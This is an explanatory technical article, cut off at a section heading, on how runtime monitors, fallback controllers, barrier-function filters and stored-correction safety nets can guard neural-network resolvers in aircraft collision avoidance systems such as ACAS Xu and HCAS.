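# Runtime monitors and shields for neural aircraft collision avoidance

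## What does a neural collision avoidance system advise, and how can it go wrong?

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when one threatens to come too close, issues an advisory, which is a manoeuvre for the pilot or autopilot to fly. Flight planning and air traffic control keep most aircraft apart. The onboard system is the last layer of protection and acts mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. Airliners today carry TCAS II, which follows hand-written rules. A newer family, ACAS X, picks its advisories using large tables of scores that an optimisation program computes before flight. Researchers have also proposed neural networks, some of which copy the ACAS X tables while others learn from scratch in simulation.

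A network of either kind, a neural resolver for short, will sometimes give the wrong advisory. Researchers have therefore added a runtime monitor, which checks in flight whether the advisory is safe, and a fallback, which supplies another advisory when the check fails. How much the monitor and fallback can help depends on where the error comes from.

### One encounter, second by second

The ownship is the aircraft that carries the system, and the intruder is the other aircraft. The ownship's transponder, radar and cameras feed a tracker, which estimates the intruder's position and motion. ACAS Xu, the ACAS X variant for uncrewed aircraft, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. Its turn logic takes seven inputs.

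| Symbol | Quantity |
|---|---|
| ρ | range: distance from ownship to intruder |
| θ | bearing: angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading |
| ψ | relative heading: the intruder's direction of flight compared with the ownship's |
| v_own | ownship speed |
| v_int | intruder speed |
| τ | time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation |
| a_prev | the previous advisory |

About once a second, the system takes these values and selects one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no manoeuvre is needed. Weak left and weak right are turns of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right are turns of 3 degrees per second. The inputs include the previous advisory so that the system does not switch between left and right without good reason.

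*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) uses a case in which the system has little time to act. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude, the ownship at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. The ownship's sensors first detect the intruder at 8,000 feet, and coming within 500 feet counts as a collision. If the two meet head-on, the gap closes at 1,300 feet per second and shrinks to 500 feet in about six seconds. Each advisory takes effect one second after the measurement it is based on, so the ownship can follow perhaps five of them. In five seconds, a strong turn changes its heading by 15 degrees and moves it about 450 feet sideways, slightly less than the 500 feet it needs.

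That is a harsh case. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the ACAS Xu standard requires head-on detection at 14 nautical miles, which gives more than a minute at the same speeds. That is usually enough time for the next advisory to correct a bad one, but with only six seconds, one bad advisory may decide whether the aircraft collide.

The usual measure of failure is the near mid-air collision (NMAC). Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) give the standard threshold in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* as less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet horizontally. They estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs are actual collisions. Studies that keep both aircraft at the same altitude, like the case above, use only the 500-foot horizontal threshold.

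### How ACAS X scores an advisory

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. The designers specify the possible states of the encounter, the available advisories, the probability of each next state given the current state and an advisory, and a reward. The reward consists mostly of penalties, with a very large one for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Without the smaller penalties, the system would alert constantly and pilots would stop trusting it.

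From these ingredients a computer works out a score Q for every pair of state and advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write the rule as:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward for advisory a in state s, and T is the probability that the encounter moves to state s′. The sum is over all next states, and the maximum is over all next advisories a′. The discount factor γ keeps the calculation stable. An advisory's score is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted average score of what follows, assuming the system chooses the highest-scoring advisory at each later step. In ACAS X, the calculation starts at the moment of potential collision and works backwards in time until every state has a score for each advisory.

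In flight, ACAS X only has to look up the scores. The tracker supplies a set of possible states, each with a weight. To allow for sensor noise, ACAS X averages the scores over that set and picks the advisory with the highest average. Some versions store costs instead of scores and pick the lowest.

The best-scoring choice can still end in a collision. Katz, Moss and colleagues point to a region of an example table where a collision is imminent and the best-scoring choice is to give no advisory, because no available manoeuvre would prevent the collision and an alert would only add a penalty. When later researchers call a network's output "correct", they generally mean that it matches the table.

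### From a two-gigabyte table to 45 small networks

The tables can be too large for aircraft hardware. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe an early ACAS Xu table for turns that was hundreds of gigabytes when first computed. Thinning out the grid by a factor of 180 left 120 million states with five scores each, and these 600 million numbers still took more than 2 GB. The table would have had to be under about 120 MB to fit the existing certified avionics considered in the paper, and certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive.

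Decision trees, a conventional compression method, picked a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states, even at sizes of up to 100 MB. A single 2.4 MB neural network did so in 2.02%. Much of that accuracy came from the training method. Ordinary training penalises every error in a score alike, but an error matters far more when it changes which advisory ranks first. Julian and colleagues penalised such errors more heavily, and agreement with the table rose from 72–74% to 90–94% in states where the table calls for a turn.

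The single network was also fifty times slower than the table. Julian and colleagues therefore split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Only one runs at a time. It takes the remaining five quantities as input and returns five scores. The set fits in less than 3 MB.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the table produced 147 NMACs per million, and the first set of 45 networks produced 185. Two changes to the training data lowered the networks' rate to 145. They also reduced the share of encounters with a reversed advisory from 4.75% to 3.14%, still above the table's 2.70%. In simulation, the final networks seem about as safe as the table, because if the rates are plain counts, the difference is only about 20 NMACs in 10 million encounters, which could easily be due to chance.

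Simulation samples a finite number of encounters, but a network accepts infinitely many inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) addressed this gap with a solver that either finds an input on which a network breaks a stated rule or proves that none exists. They proved that none of the 42 networks they tested for one rule outputs "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the intruder directly ahead, but they also found networks that broke other rules. The full set of 45 networks has since become a standard test case for verification tools, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) still uses it.

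Much of the later research uses two simpler systems that Julian and Kochenderfer modelled on early ACAS X prototypes and released as open source.

- **HCAS** issues the five turn advisories and holds both aircraft's speeds constant. Its 40 networks shrink a table of 40.6 MB to 442 KB and match its advisory 97.9% of the time.
- **VCAS** issues nine vertical advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Its nine networks take 103 KB against 1.22 GB for the table and match it 94.9% of the time. Part of that saving comes from leaving out the intruder's vertical rate, so these networks cover only intruders in level flight.

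Both are far smaller than the real system. For each part of the problem that HCAS gives to one network, Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid over ACAS Xu's full operating range would hold about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. A method that works on HCAS may well work on ACAS Xu, but the memory and computing figures measured on HCAS will not apply.

ACAS Xu may no longer need a neural network to fit on an aircraft. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reduces five 944 MB tables to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB each. Its decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no tests on the digits of the state, return the same advisory as the table at every grid point. However, they store only the winning advisory, not the scores ACAS Xu needs when it has to weigh several intruders at once.

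### Resolvers that learn by trial and error

The second kind of neural resolver is trained by reinforcement learning rather than from a table. The network controls simulated aircraft and receives rewards and penalties, and training adjusts it towards actions that lead to higher reward. The trained network may separate traffic by changing aircraft's speed or heading.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to keep delivery drones apart as they follow fixed routes through a city. Every second, each drone slows down by 2.57 metres per second, speeds up by the same amount or holds its speed. All the drones run the same network. Its input is a small grid of numbers with one row for the drone running it (the ownship) and one for each nearby drone (an intruder), giving position, heading, speed,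 distance to destination and last action. The reward penalises closeness to other drones and unnecessary speed changes.

Speed changes suit this earlier stage of keeping traffic apart better than they suit a last-moment escape. Katz, Moss and colleagues report that studies of speed advisories found limited benefit in the short time available for collision avoidance. A network trained this way also has no reference answers, which matters more to anyone who wants to guard it. An engineer can compare an HCAS network with its table, state by state, and list the disagreements, but to check Zongo and colleagues' network, someone must first decide what the right action would have been.

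### Research prototypes, not equipment in service

All the neural resolvers described here are research prototypes, and the evidence suggests that none is in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration has issued a technical standard order (a specification for manufacturers) for ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X. However, ACAS Xa looks up its advisories in a table.

Press accounts can blur the difference. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, refers to onboard databases "developed with machine learning", and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) includes a description of ACAS X as "informed by AI". Either phrase could describe an optimised table. A May 2026 commentary on the International Federation of Airworthiness website goes further, stating that deep neural networks compress the onboard versions.

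The better evidence suggests otherwise. Katz, Moss and colleagues, several of whom work at the laboratory that developed the ACAS X logic, describe that logic as a numeric table. They mention neural compression only as recent research and expect certifying neural networks to require new regulatory processes. Christensen and colleagues, writing in August 2026, also treat a certified neural version as not yet achieved.

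### Three places where an error can arise

Even when the sensor and tracker data are correct, the network can return a different advisory from the table's. Boniol and colleagues measured how often this happens in five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The networks matched the table in 92% to 99% of states where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it calls for a turn. An average over all states hides the lower agreement on turns, because "clear of conflict" fills most of the table.

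The second range is much worse than the 90–94% that Julian and colleagues reported for turns, but some of the gap may not be due to errors by the networks. They learned from a table with 120 million states in total, whereas each of the five tables in the newer comparison has nearly 90 million, so the networks were evidently built from a different version. Not every mismatch is dangerous. A weak left in place of a strong left may still clear the intruder, but a turn towards the intruder may not. In either case, the true state of the encounter is available on board, so a monitor that reads it has the information needed to flag the advisory.

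**Only the network's input is altered.** The tracker's estimate is sound, but the network receives different numbers. A change chosen to cause a wrong output is called an adversarial perturbation. It can be small, because a slight shift in range or bearing is enough to change the advisory when an encounter is near the border between two advisory regions. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved for certain inputs that no perturbation below a given size changes the advisory, but this guarantee covers only those inputs and their surroundings. The attack is demanding because the attacker must alter the data between the tracker and the network while leaving everything else unchanged. Even then, a monitor with its own feed from the tracker still receives the correct estimate.

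**The traffic estimate is false.** The network may work as intended and return the right advisory for a situation that does not exist. Small drones are especially vulnerable because, in the traffic Zongo and colleagues describe, each drone works out its own position by GPS and broadcasts it to the others, without the radar checks that airliners have. Reflections from tall buildings alone can shift a GPS position by 10 to 60 metres, and deliberate GPS spoofing succeeded in 5% to 40% of attempts in the field trials they cite. When one cause corrupts the signal across a whole neighbourhood, the positions of the ownship and every intruder can be wrong at the same time.

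When a false estimate misleads the network, a monitor that uses the same estimate will check the advisory against the same false data and may well approve it. This is called a shared-input failure. The weighted averaging in ACAS X offers limited help because it covers the noise that the tracker expects, and a consistent false track can produce a tight cluster of possible states around the wrong position.

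Even ordinary measurement error can prevent a proof of safety. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that HCAS avoids every NMAC if both aircraft turn within tight limits. When they allowed the intruder's measured position to be off by up to 5% of its range, the proof no longer held. In many regions the network could now output either strong left or strong right, so they could not rule out that it would keep reversing the turn until the aircraft collided. They did not demonstrate such a collision, and they expected that heavier penalties for reversals, or a rule against repeated ones, would fix the problem.

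## How does a runtime monitor take control from a neural network?

Engineers who want to use a neural resolver without having to trust it usually start from the Simplex architecture, which dates from the late 1990s. It has three parts. The untrusted controller, here the network, proposes actions. The fallback is a simpler, verified controller that keeps the aircraft safe, even if it does nothing else well. The decision module, which consists of the runtime monitor and a switch, determines which of the two controls the aircraft. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, describes much the same arrangement for aircraft systems.

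Each time the network proposes an advisory, the decision module goes through four steps:

1. It takes the current state of the encounter and the proposed advisory, and works out where the aircraft could be one time step later.
2. It checks whether the fallback could still keep the aircraft safe from there.
3. If so, the network's advisory goes through unchanged.
4. If not, the fallback takes over and the network's advisory goes unused.

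These steps do not establish that the advisory is the best one. Sha, one of the originators of Simplex, explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that it is often impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct. Carrying out the command is still safe if the simple controller could recover from the result. This test suits networks trained by reinforcement learning, which have no table of correct answers to compare with.

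Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example in service. Its normal flight control software is complex and was written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller is based on control laws from the older 747, which have been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

### The switch must come while the fallback can still work

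A monitor must take control before two aircraft get too close, while there is still time to keep them apart. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not crashed yet, but it can no longer brake in time.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the exact condition. Let U be the set of unsafe states, for instance all those that count as an NMAC. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the aircraft is in state s and carries out command a, and let β(s) be the command that the fallback would give in s. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states with two properties:

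- No state in R is also in U.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R as well.

The monitor must switch to the fallback whenever f(s, a) lies outside R. If the aircraft starts in R, its next state is also in R, either because the monitor has checked the network's command or because the fallback keeps the aircraft in R. The same holds at every later step, so the aircraft never enters U, whatever the network commands. Engineers therefore need to verify only the monitor and the fallback.

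R depends on what the fallback can do. A ground rover that brakes at its maximum deceleration a_max needs v²/(2a_max) to stop from speed v, so its R consists of the states in which every obstacle is farther away than that. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so its fallback must bring it to some other safe state, such as a holding circle.

The monitor may have to switch early when two aircraft approach each other quickly. In the head-on encounter that Clavière and colleagues studied, the gap closes at 1,300 feet per second. Suppose the fallback is a strong turn that takes effect after one second and then needs a little over five seconds to move the ownship 500 feet sideways. The aircraft close by about 8,100 feet during the delay and the turn, so the monitor must switch before the gap is that small, even if the intruder flies straight on. In that study, however, the sensors first detect the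 intruder at 8,000 feet, when the aircraft are already outside R, so no monitor with this fallback could guarantee their separation. Detection at 14 nautical miles, as the ACAS Xu standard requires, would give the network almost a minute to act before the monitor had to switch.

To decide whether a command would take the aircraft out of R, the monitor can simulate one step ahead or compute the reachable set, which covers every state the aircraft could get to. A cruder method shrinks R by the largest possible one-step change in the state and switches to the fallback as soon as the aircraft leaves the smaller region. All these methods start from the current state s, which Phan and colleagues assume the network and the fallback both know in full. They add that a system can often reconstruct missing parts of the state from earlier measurements, but that this is error-prone.

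### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the fallback keeps control until a person re-enables the other controller. This suits collision avoidance poorly, because one rejected advisory would remove the network for the rest of the flight. The simplest alternative is to return control as soon as the danger condition clears, but the network may then immediately repeat its mistake.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters guards a human pilot instead of a network. When it takes over, it keeps control only until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

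The Neural Simplex Architecture automatically returns control to the network, but under a stricter condition than the one for taking it away. In one version, the monitor simulates the network's behaviour several steps ahead and returns control only if no new override would follow. In another, the system must first move well away from the boundary where the fallback takes over. Phan and colleagues tested the second version on a simulated rover. When the rover is moving at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. The network regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

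While the fallback is in control, the network keeps proposing commands, which are not carried out, and a training program penalises those that would have triggered an override. The monitor intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the program about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the monitor from 1,000 starting points. The network made an unrecoverable move in 100 runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards. The share of runs that reached the target rose from 86.5% to 97%. The safety argument still holds after retraining because it does not depend on the network.

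It is less clear that an aircraft could gather enough experience this way. At one decision per second, 71,000 updates would take nearly 20 hours of flying under the fallback, and collision avoidance acts mostly in the last minute of rare encounters. Some tasks need far fewer updates; a deliberately undertrained controller for an artificial pancreas stopped making unrecoverable moves after 61.

### Learning when to switch

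The soundness condition is useful only if the designer can work out R, which is hard for a small drone with an off-the-shelf autopilot in gusty wind. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) had a program learn the switching rule instead. Their simulated six-rotor drone had to follow a route inside a box of permitted airspace. The fallback cut the motors and opened a parachute, so the monitor could not hand control back.

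The program lost 1 point if the drone left the box and a smaller amount, α, if it opened the parachute. Raising α makes the monitor less likely to intervene. The monitor was a weighted sum of nine quantities: the drone's distance to the edge of the box and its speed, each in three directions; the wind in two directions; and whether the parachute was already out. Lazarus and colleagues avoided a neural network here because it would be hard to verify. At first, the parachute opened in every training run. They solved this by starting from the records of a simpler monitor, which opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge.

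The wind was strong enough to blow an unguarded drone out of the box about a quarter of the time. In these conditions, the learned monitor consistently achieved a better trade-off between keeping the drone inside the box and opening the parachute than the fixed-distance rule. There is no proof that it always switches in time. The monitor also received position, speed and wind from the simulator, whereas a real drone would have to estimate them.

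*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to find a rule that leaves the untrusted controller in charge as much as possible while still guaranteeing safety. In simulations with three-dimensional aircraft models, the method used that controller more than existing methods did and kept the safety guarantee. The guarantee applies to a real aircraft only as far as the model is accurate.

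### Filtering: changing the command as little as possible

A switch replaces the whole command, even when a small correction would do. A filter looks for the safe command closest to the one the controller wanted. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, a measure of safety margin that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Control Barrier Functions*. The condition is:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

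Here x is the state and h(x) is the margin, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The rate at which the margin changes over time, dh/dt, depends on both the state and the command u. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. (It has nothing to do with the penalty α in the drone experiment.)

Suppose h is an aircraft's height above a minimum altitude, the command sets its rate of descent directly, and α(h) is 0.1 × h per second. At 1,000 feet above the minimum, the aircraft may descend at up to 100 feet per second. At 100 feet the limit is 10 feet per second, and at the minimum the aircraft may not descend. If a gust pushes it below the minimum, h is negative and the condition requires a climb.

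At each moment, the filter chooses the command u that minimises ½‖u − u_des‖² among those that meet the condition. Here u_des is the controller's original command, and the double bars measure the size of the difference. If u_des already meets the condition, the filter passes it through unchanged.

Aircraft complicate this in two ways. Because they can turn and climb only within limits, it is difficult to find an h for which a permitted command always exists. A filter also works best on commands it can vary smoothly, but a resolver like HCAS chooses among five turn advisories, so the smallest possible correction is a change from one advisory to the next.

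Both Phan's monitor and the barrier condition treat the state as known. If the true margin is 100 feet but the sensors measure 1,000, the filter in the example would allow a descent ten times too fast.

### Barrier functions on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report what they believe to be the first use of barrier functions to control a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified to test autonomous flight, flew five times from Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. The tests involved no neural network, and a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

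The filter, called Guardrails, enforced limits of 0.2 to 4 g on the load on the pilot and 18,700 to 22,700 feet on altitude. It also enforced a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft was not allowed to cross. An onboard Lockheed Martin module passed the aircraft's measured state to the filter and converted the filter's commands for the flight controls.

Guardrails does not solve the minimisation problem above. Its fallback is a level 180-degree turn, and it repeatedly simulates that turn from the current state and records the smallest safety margin along the way. It then mixes the two commands:

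command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises smoothly to 1 as the margin shrinks to zero. For a model with many variables, this requires less computing than the usual method. The load limit was even simpler, because the filter cut off any request outside the permitted range.

The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and never crossed the geofence. In one test, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards the boundary while the filter held the aircraft parallel to it. In another, ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed several limits. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, although the measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The filter had restricted the command correctly, but the aircraft overshot it.

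When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the filter. Stronger intervention would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. The filter also began to intervene earlier than necessary near the minimum altitude.

For a neural resolver, the pilot's attacks are the most useful part of these tests because they show a filter withstanding commands chosen to cause trouble. An attacker might provoke similar commands by altering only the network's input. But the filter received real measurements from the aircraft's own systems, and nobody tested it with false ones. Its model of the aircraft also left out wind, and the tests involved no other aircraft. Unlike a geofence, an intruder moves, and the ownship has to estimate its position. Singletary and colleagues leave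 collision avoidance between aircraft to future work.

### What needless overrides cost

Pilots have little patience with unnecessary overrides. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" as their first requirement, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection.

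In a 1995 study of when an activation is too early, pilots dived towards the ground and began a recovery when they felt they had to. The developers measured each activation by the time left until the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds, and did not count an activation as a nuisance if less time than that remained. The system can wait this long because the terrain is on a stored map and does not move. A collision monitor must allow for the intruder's possible manoeuvres, and the more of them it allows for, the earlier it must intervene.

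Repeated switching is another problem. The fallback steers away until the monitor returns control, the network steers back, and the cycle repeats. In collision avoidance, this could mean alternating left and right turns, a pattern that Julian and Kochenderfer could not rule out when they allowed for error in the measured range. ACAS X penalizes reversals in its scores, but those penalties do not affect a separate fallback unless its designers add them. Widening the gap between the conditions for taking and returning control helps, as on Phan's rover. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes mixing the two controllers' outputs in changing proportions, as Guardrails does, to avoid abrupt transitions. The VISTA's bobbing suggests that mixing alone does not remove the problem.

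The two controllers can also block each other. A team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a formally verified fallback for aircraft collision avoidance. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) report in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* that the team then realised the fallback and the primary controller might interfere so much that the aircraft made little progress towards its goal. Their account includes no measurements, so it is hard to say how often this would happen. The concern led the team to start a second project, which tried to verify the network directly and ended with a demonstration on a network trained to avoid other aircraft. Filters have a similar weakness, in that they can cause some systems to settle in an undesirable state, the subject of *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable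 Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020).

A guard can make the network worse if it is present during training. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum. For some controllers, a guard replaced every unrecoverable command with a safe one, and the training program learned only from the replacement. In tests from 1,000 starting points, every run with these controllers ended in an unrecoverable command. Controllers trained with a penalty for their own unrecoverable commands issued none. The first group had not learned which commands to avoid, because its training never included the consequences of unrecoverable ones.

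### Two-way links between network and monitor

In most Simplex designs, the monitor can overrule the network, but the two exchange nothing else. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a design for road vehicles, adds a link in each direction. Its safety layer uses a verified, non-neural method to detect obstacles by laser, and brakes to a stop if the neural driving system has missed one.

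Through the first link, the safety layer sends the driving system the constraint that its proposed action would break, such as the position of an obstacle the system missed, and requests a new plan. The safety layer brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe. In a simulation with an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, 29 of 39 runs reached the end of the route. A resolver might similarly choose a right turn after receiving feedback that a left turn is unsafe, if there is time for a second attempt.

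The second link lets the safety layer use the network's estimate of where the lanes are, so it does not have to brake for an obstacle in the next lane. Completed routes rose from 1 in 10 to 7 in 10, with no collisions. Each figure comes from only ten runs, and Bansal and colleagues tested the two links separately, in different simulators.

Safety standards normally prohibit a safety layer from relying on unverified neural outputs. Bansal and colleagues argue that an exception is sound when neither the output nor the guarded function feeds into the other. They prove that using output from an earlier stage that feeds the guarded function would break the original guarantee, because a single fault could then affect both that function and the safety layer.

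The definition used by Bansal and colleagues still allows two functions to share a source. Lane and obstacle detection use the same sensors, and in the tests of this second link one neural network produced both. If both are wrong together, a safety layer that borrows lane estimates is less effective than one that borrows nothing. For example, if each fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each link in their model, the chance of a system failure is 75% without a safety layer, 50% with one that borrows nothing, and 62.5% with one that borrows lane estimates. Bansal and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee, and they also assume that no sensor fails, that the lane estimates are correct and that obstacles do not move. The guarantee therefore cannot be applied directly to aircraft collision avoidance, where the obstacles include other moving aircraft.

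### When the monitor's own data are wrong

Auto GCAS is not allowed to start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because an override based on false data can itself cause a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit, which, without a check, might lead the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Common checks confirm that each component is still sending signals and that its values fall within a reasonable range. However, a false intruder track with a believable position and speed could pass both checks.

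*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still proposes Simplex as the runtime safeguard for vehicles that use large neural networks. It warns that information about uncertainty can be lost at each stage between the sensors and the final action, and it recommends that components report "unknown" when their assumptions fail. The ACAS X tracker already provides some of this information as a weighted set of possible states, but a monitor that uses only the most likely state ignores the others.

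## Can stored corrections catch every error the network makes?

A Simplex monitor tests only whether the aircraft could still recover from an advisory, not whether the advisory is the right one. For a network that copies an ACAS X table, engineers can also test whether the advisory is right, because the table has an answer for every state on its grid. Before flight, they can compare the network with the table, record every state where the two differ along with the table's advisory for that state, and load the record onto the aircraft. Researchers call this record a safety net.

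In flight, a short program called the check module searches the safety net for the current state. If it finds the state, it issues the stored advisory; otherwise, it runs the network. It never checks the network's output, so the method can catch every error only if the safety net includes every state where the network makes one.

### Cutting the input space into boxes

A table has a finite number of entries, whereas a network accepts every value in between. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, dealt with this by using the grid values of an ACAS Xu table as the edges of boxes. One box covers all ranges between two neighbouring grid values, combined with all bearings and all relative headings between two neighbouring values of their own. The table has an advisory for each of the box's eight corners. The box passes if:

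advisories the network can give anywhere in the box ⊆ advisories the table gives at the corners

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. If the advisory at all eight corners is strong left, the network must give strong left throughout the box. If some corners have strong left and the rest have weak left, the network may give either.

Sampling points inside a box would leave others unchecked, so Damour and colleagues used verification tools. The fastest, DeepPoly, overestimates the range of scores the network could produce in the box. If even the overestimate allows only permitted advisories, the box passes. Otherwise the box may still be fine, and two slower solvers, Reluplex and Planet, check it. For each network, DeepPoly ran for about 15 minutes and the solvers for another 48 to 63 hours. Every box that failed went into the safety net.

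This covered only a small part of the problem, because Damour and colleagues fixed the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, and considered only τ = 0, when the aircraft have already lost vertical separation. That left 304,000 boxes. They argued that these speeds are usually the worst case, since slower aircraft receive similar advisories, but this is not a proof for other speeds. If both speeds could vary, there would be 121 times as many boxes, about 37 million, and at the same pace the solvers would need eight to ten months for each network.

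Christensen and colleagues, who review this work in their own study of safety nets, report that the two best designs agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time and needed safety nets of only 162 kB and 39 kB. They list the networks themselves as 122 MB and 218 MB, which is hard to believe. The 122 MB design has 50 nodes in each hidden layer. Boniol and colleagues calculate that a network with six such layers takes about 53 KB, so 122 MB would hold about 2,300 of them. Either the total covers many more networks than the restricted problem needs, or the unit is wrong. Damour and colleagues did not release the details needed to reproduce their results.

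As with the networks that Boniol and colleagues tested, these averages overstate agreement at close range, where it matters most. The networks agreed less with the table as the range shortened. "Clear of conflict" makes up 95% of the table's advisories beyond 10,000 feet but only 15% within 5,000 feet.

### Checking every grid point

In *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (2024), Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues proposed a simpler safety net that stores individual points instead of boxes. In the August 2026 study, Christensen and colleagues applied this to all of HCAS and VCAS, the simplified open-source systems. They ran each network on every grid point, compared the result with the table and stored every mismatch, which requires no solver.

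Christensen and colleagues wanted each network to memorise the complete table, so they trained and tested it on all the data instead of holding some back, as machine-learning engineers normally do to detect memorisation. They also trained the final networks to reproduce only the winning advisory, not the scores behind it. For small VCAS networks, this typically cut the share of points to store by a factor of ten or more. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes did best.

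| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points stored per network, on average | about 188 | about 90,000 |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of all stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(One MiB is about 1.05 MB.)

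When Christensen and colleagues compared designs, VCAS networks typically missed a share of points ten to a hundred times smaller than HCAS networks did. In the final systems, however, the VCAS networks miss about six times the share that the HCAS networks do. A few poor VCAS networks could account for the reversal, because the earlier comparison used medians and the final figures are averages.

As an example of a single lookup in HCAS, suppose the tracker places an intruder at a range of 7,900 feet, a bearing of 12 degrees and a relative heading of −170 degrees. The aircraft have already lost vertical separation, and the previous advisory was "clear of conflict".

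1. The time value (τ = 0) and the previous advisory select one of the 40 networks and the list of corrections that belongs to it.
2. The program rounds the other three values to the nearest grid point. The grid has ranges at 7,000 and 9,000 feet and an angle every 9 degrees, so the state becomes 7,000 feet, 9 degrees and −171 degrees.
3. The check module searches for this point among the stored ones, of which an average list has about 188.
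4. If the point is there, the stored advisory goes to the pilot or autopilot. If not, the network runs on the rounded values and its advisory goes out.

Either way, the result is the table's advisory for 7,000 feet, 9 degrees and −171 degrees. The same holds for all 2.15 million grid points in HCAS. A lookup takes about 20 microseconds on a desktop processor, and the system needs one per second.

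The guarantee applies to the networks as they ran during the comparison. Another processor may round its arithmetic differently, which could change the selected advisory where two score almost the same. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, suggest running the complete check on the aircraft's own implementation or on an exact simulation of it. They applied the same kind of input rounding to networks trained on an extended HCAS table with four possible speeds for each aircraft. The larger of their two networks ran on all 860,672 states in 0.87 seconds on a single processor core. It matched the table in 98.54% of them, leaving about 12,600 mismatches. Jia and Rinard used the method to check safety rules and did not store corrections, but their timing suggests that repeating the comparison would take little time at this scale.

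### What happens between the grid points

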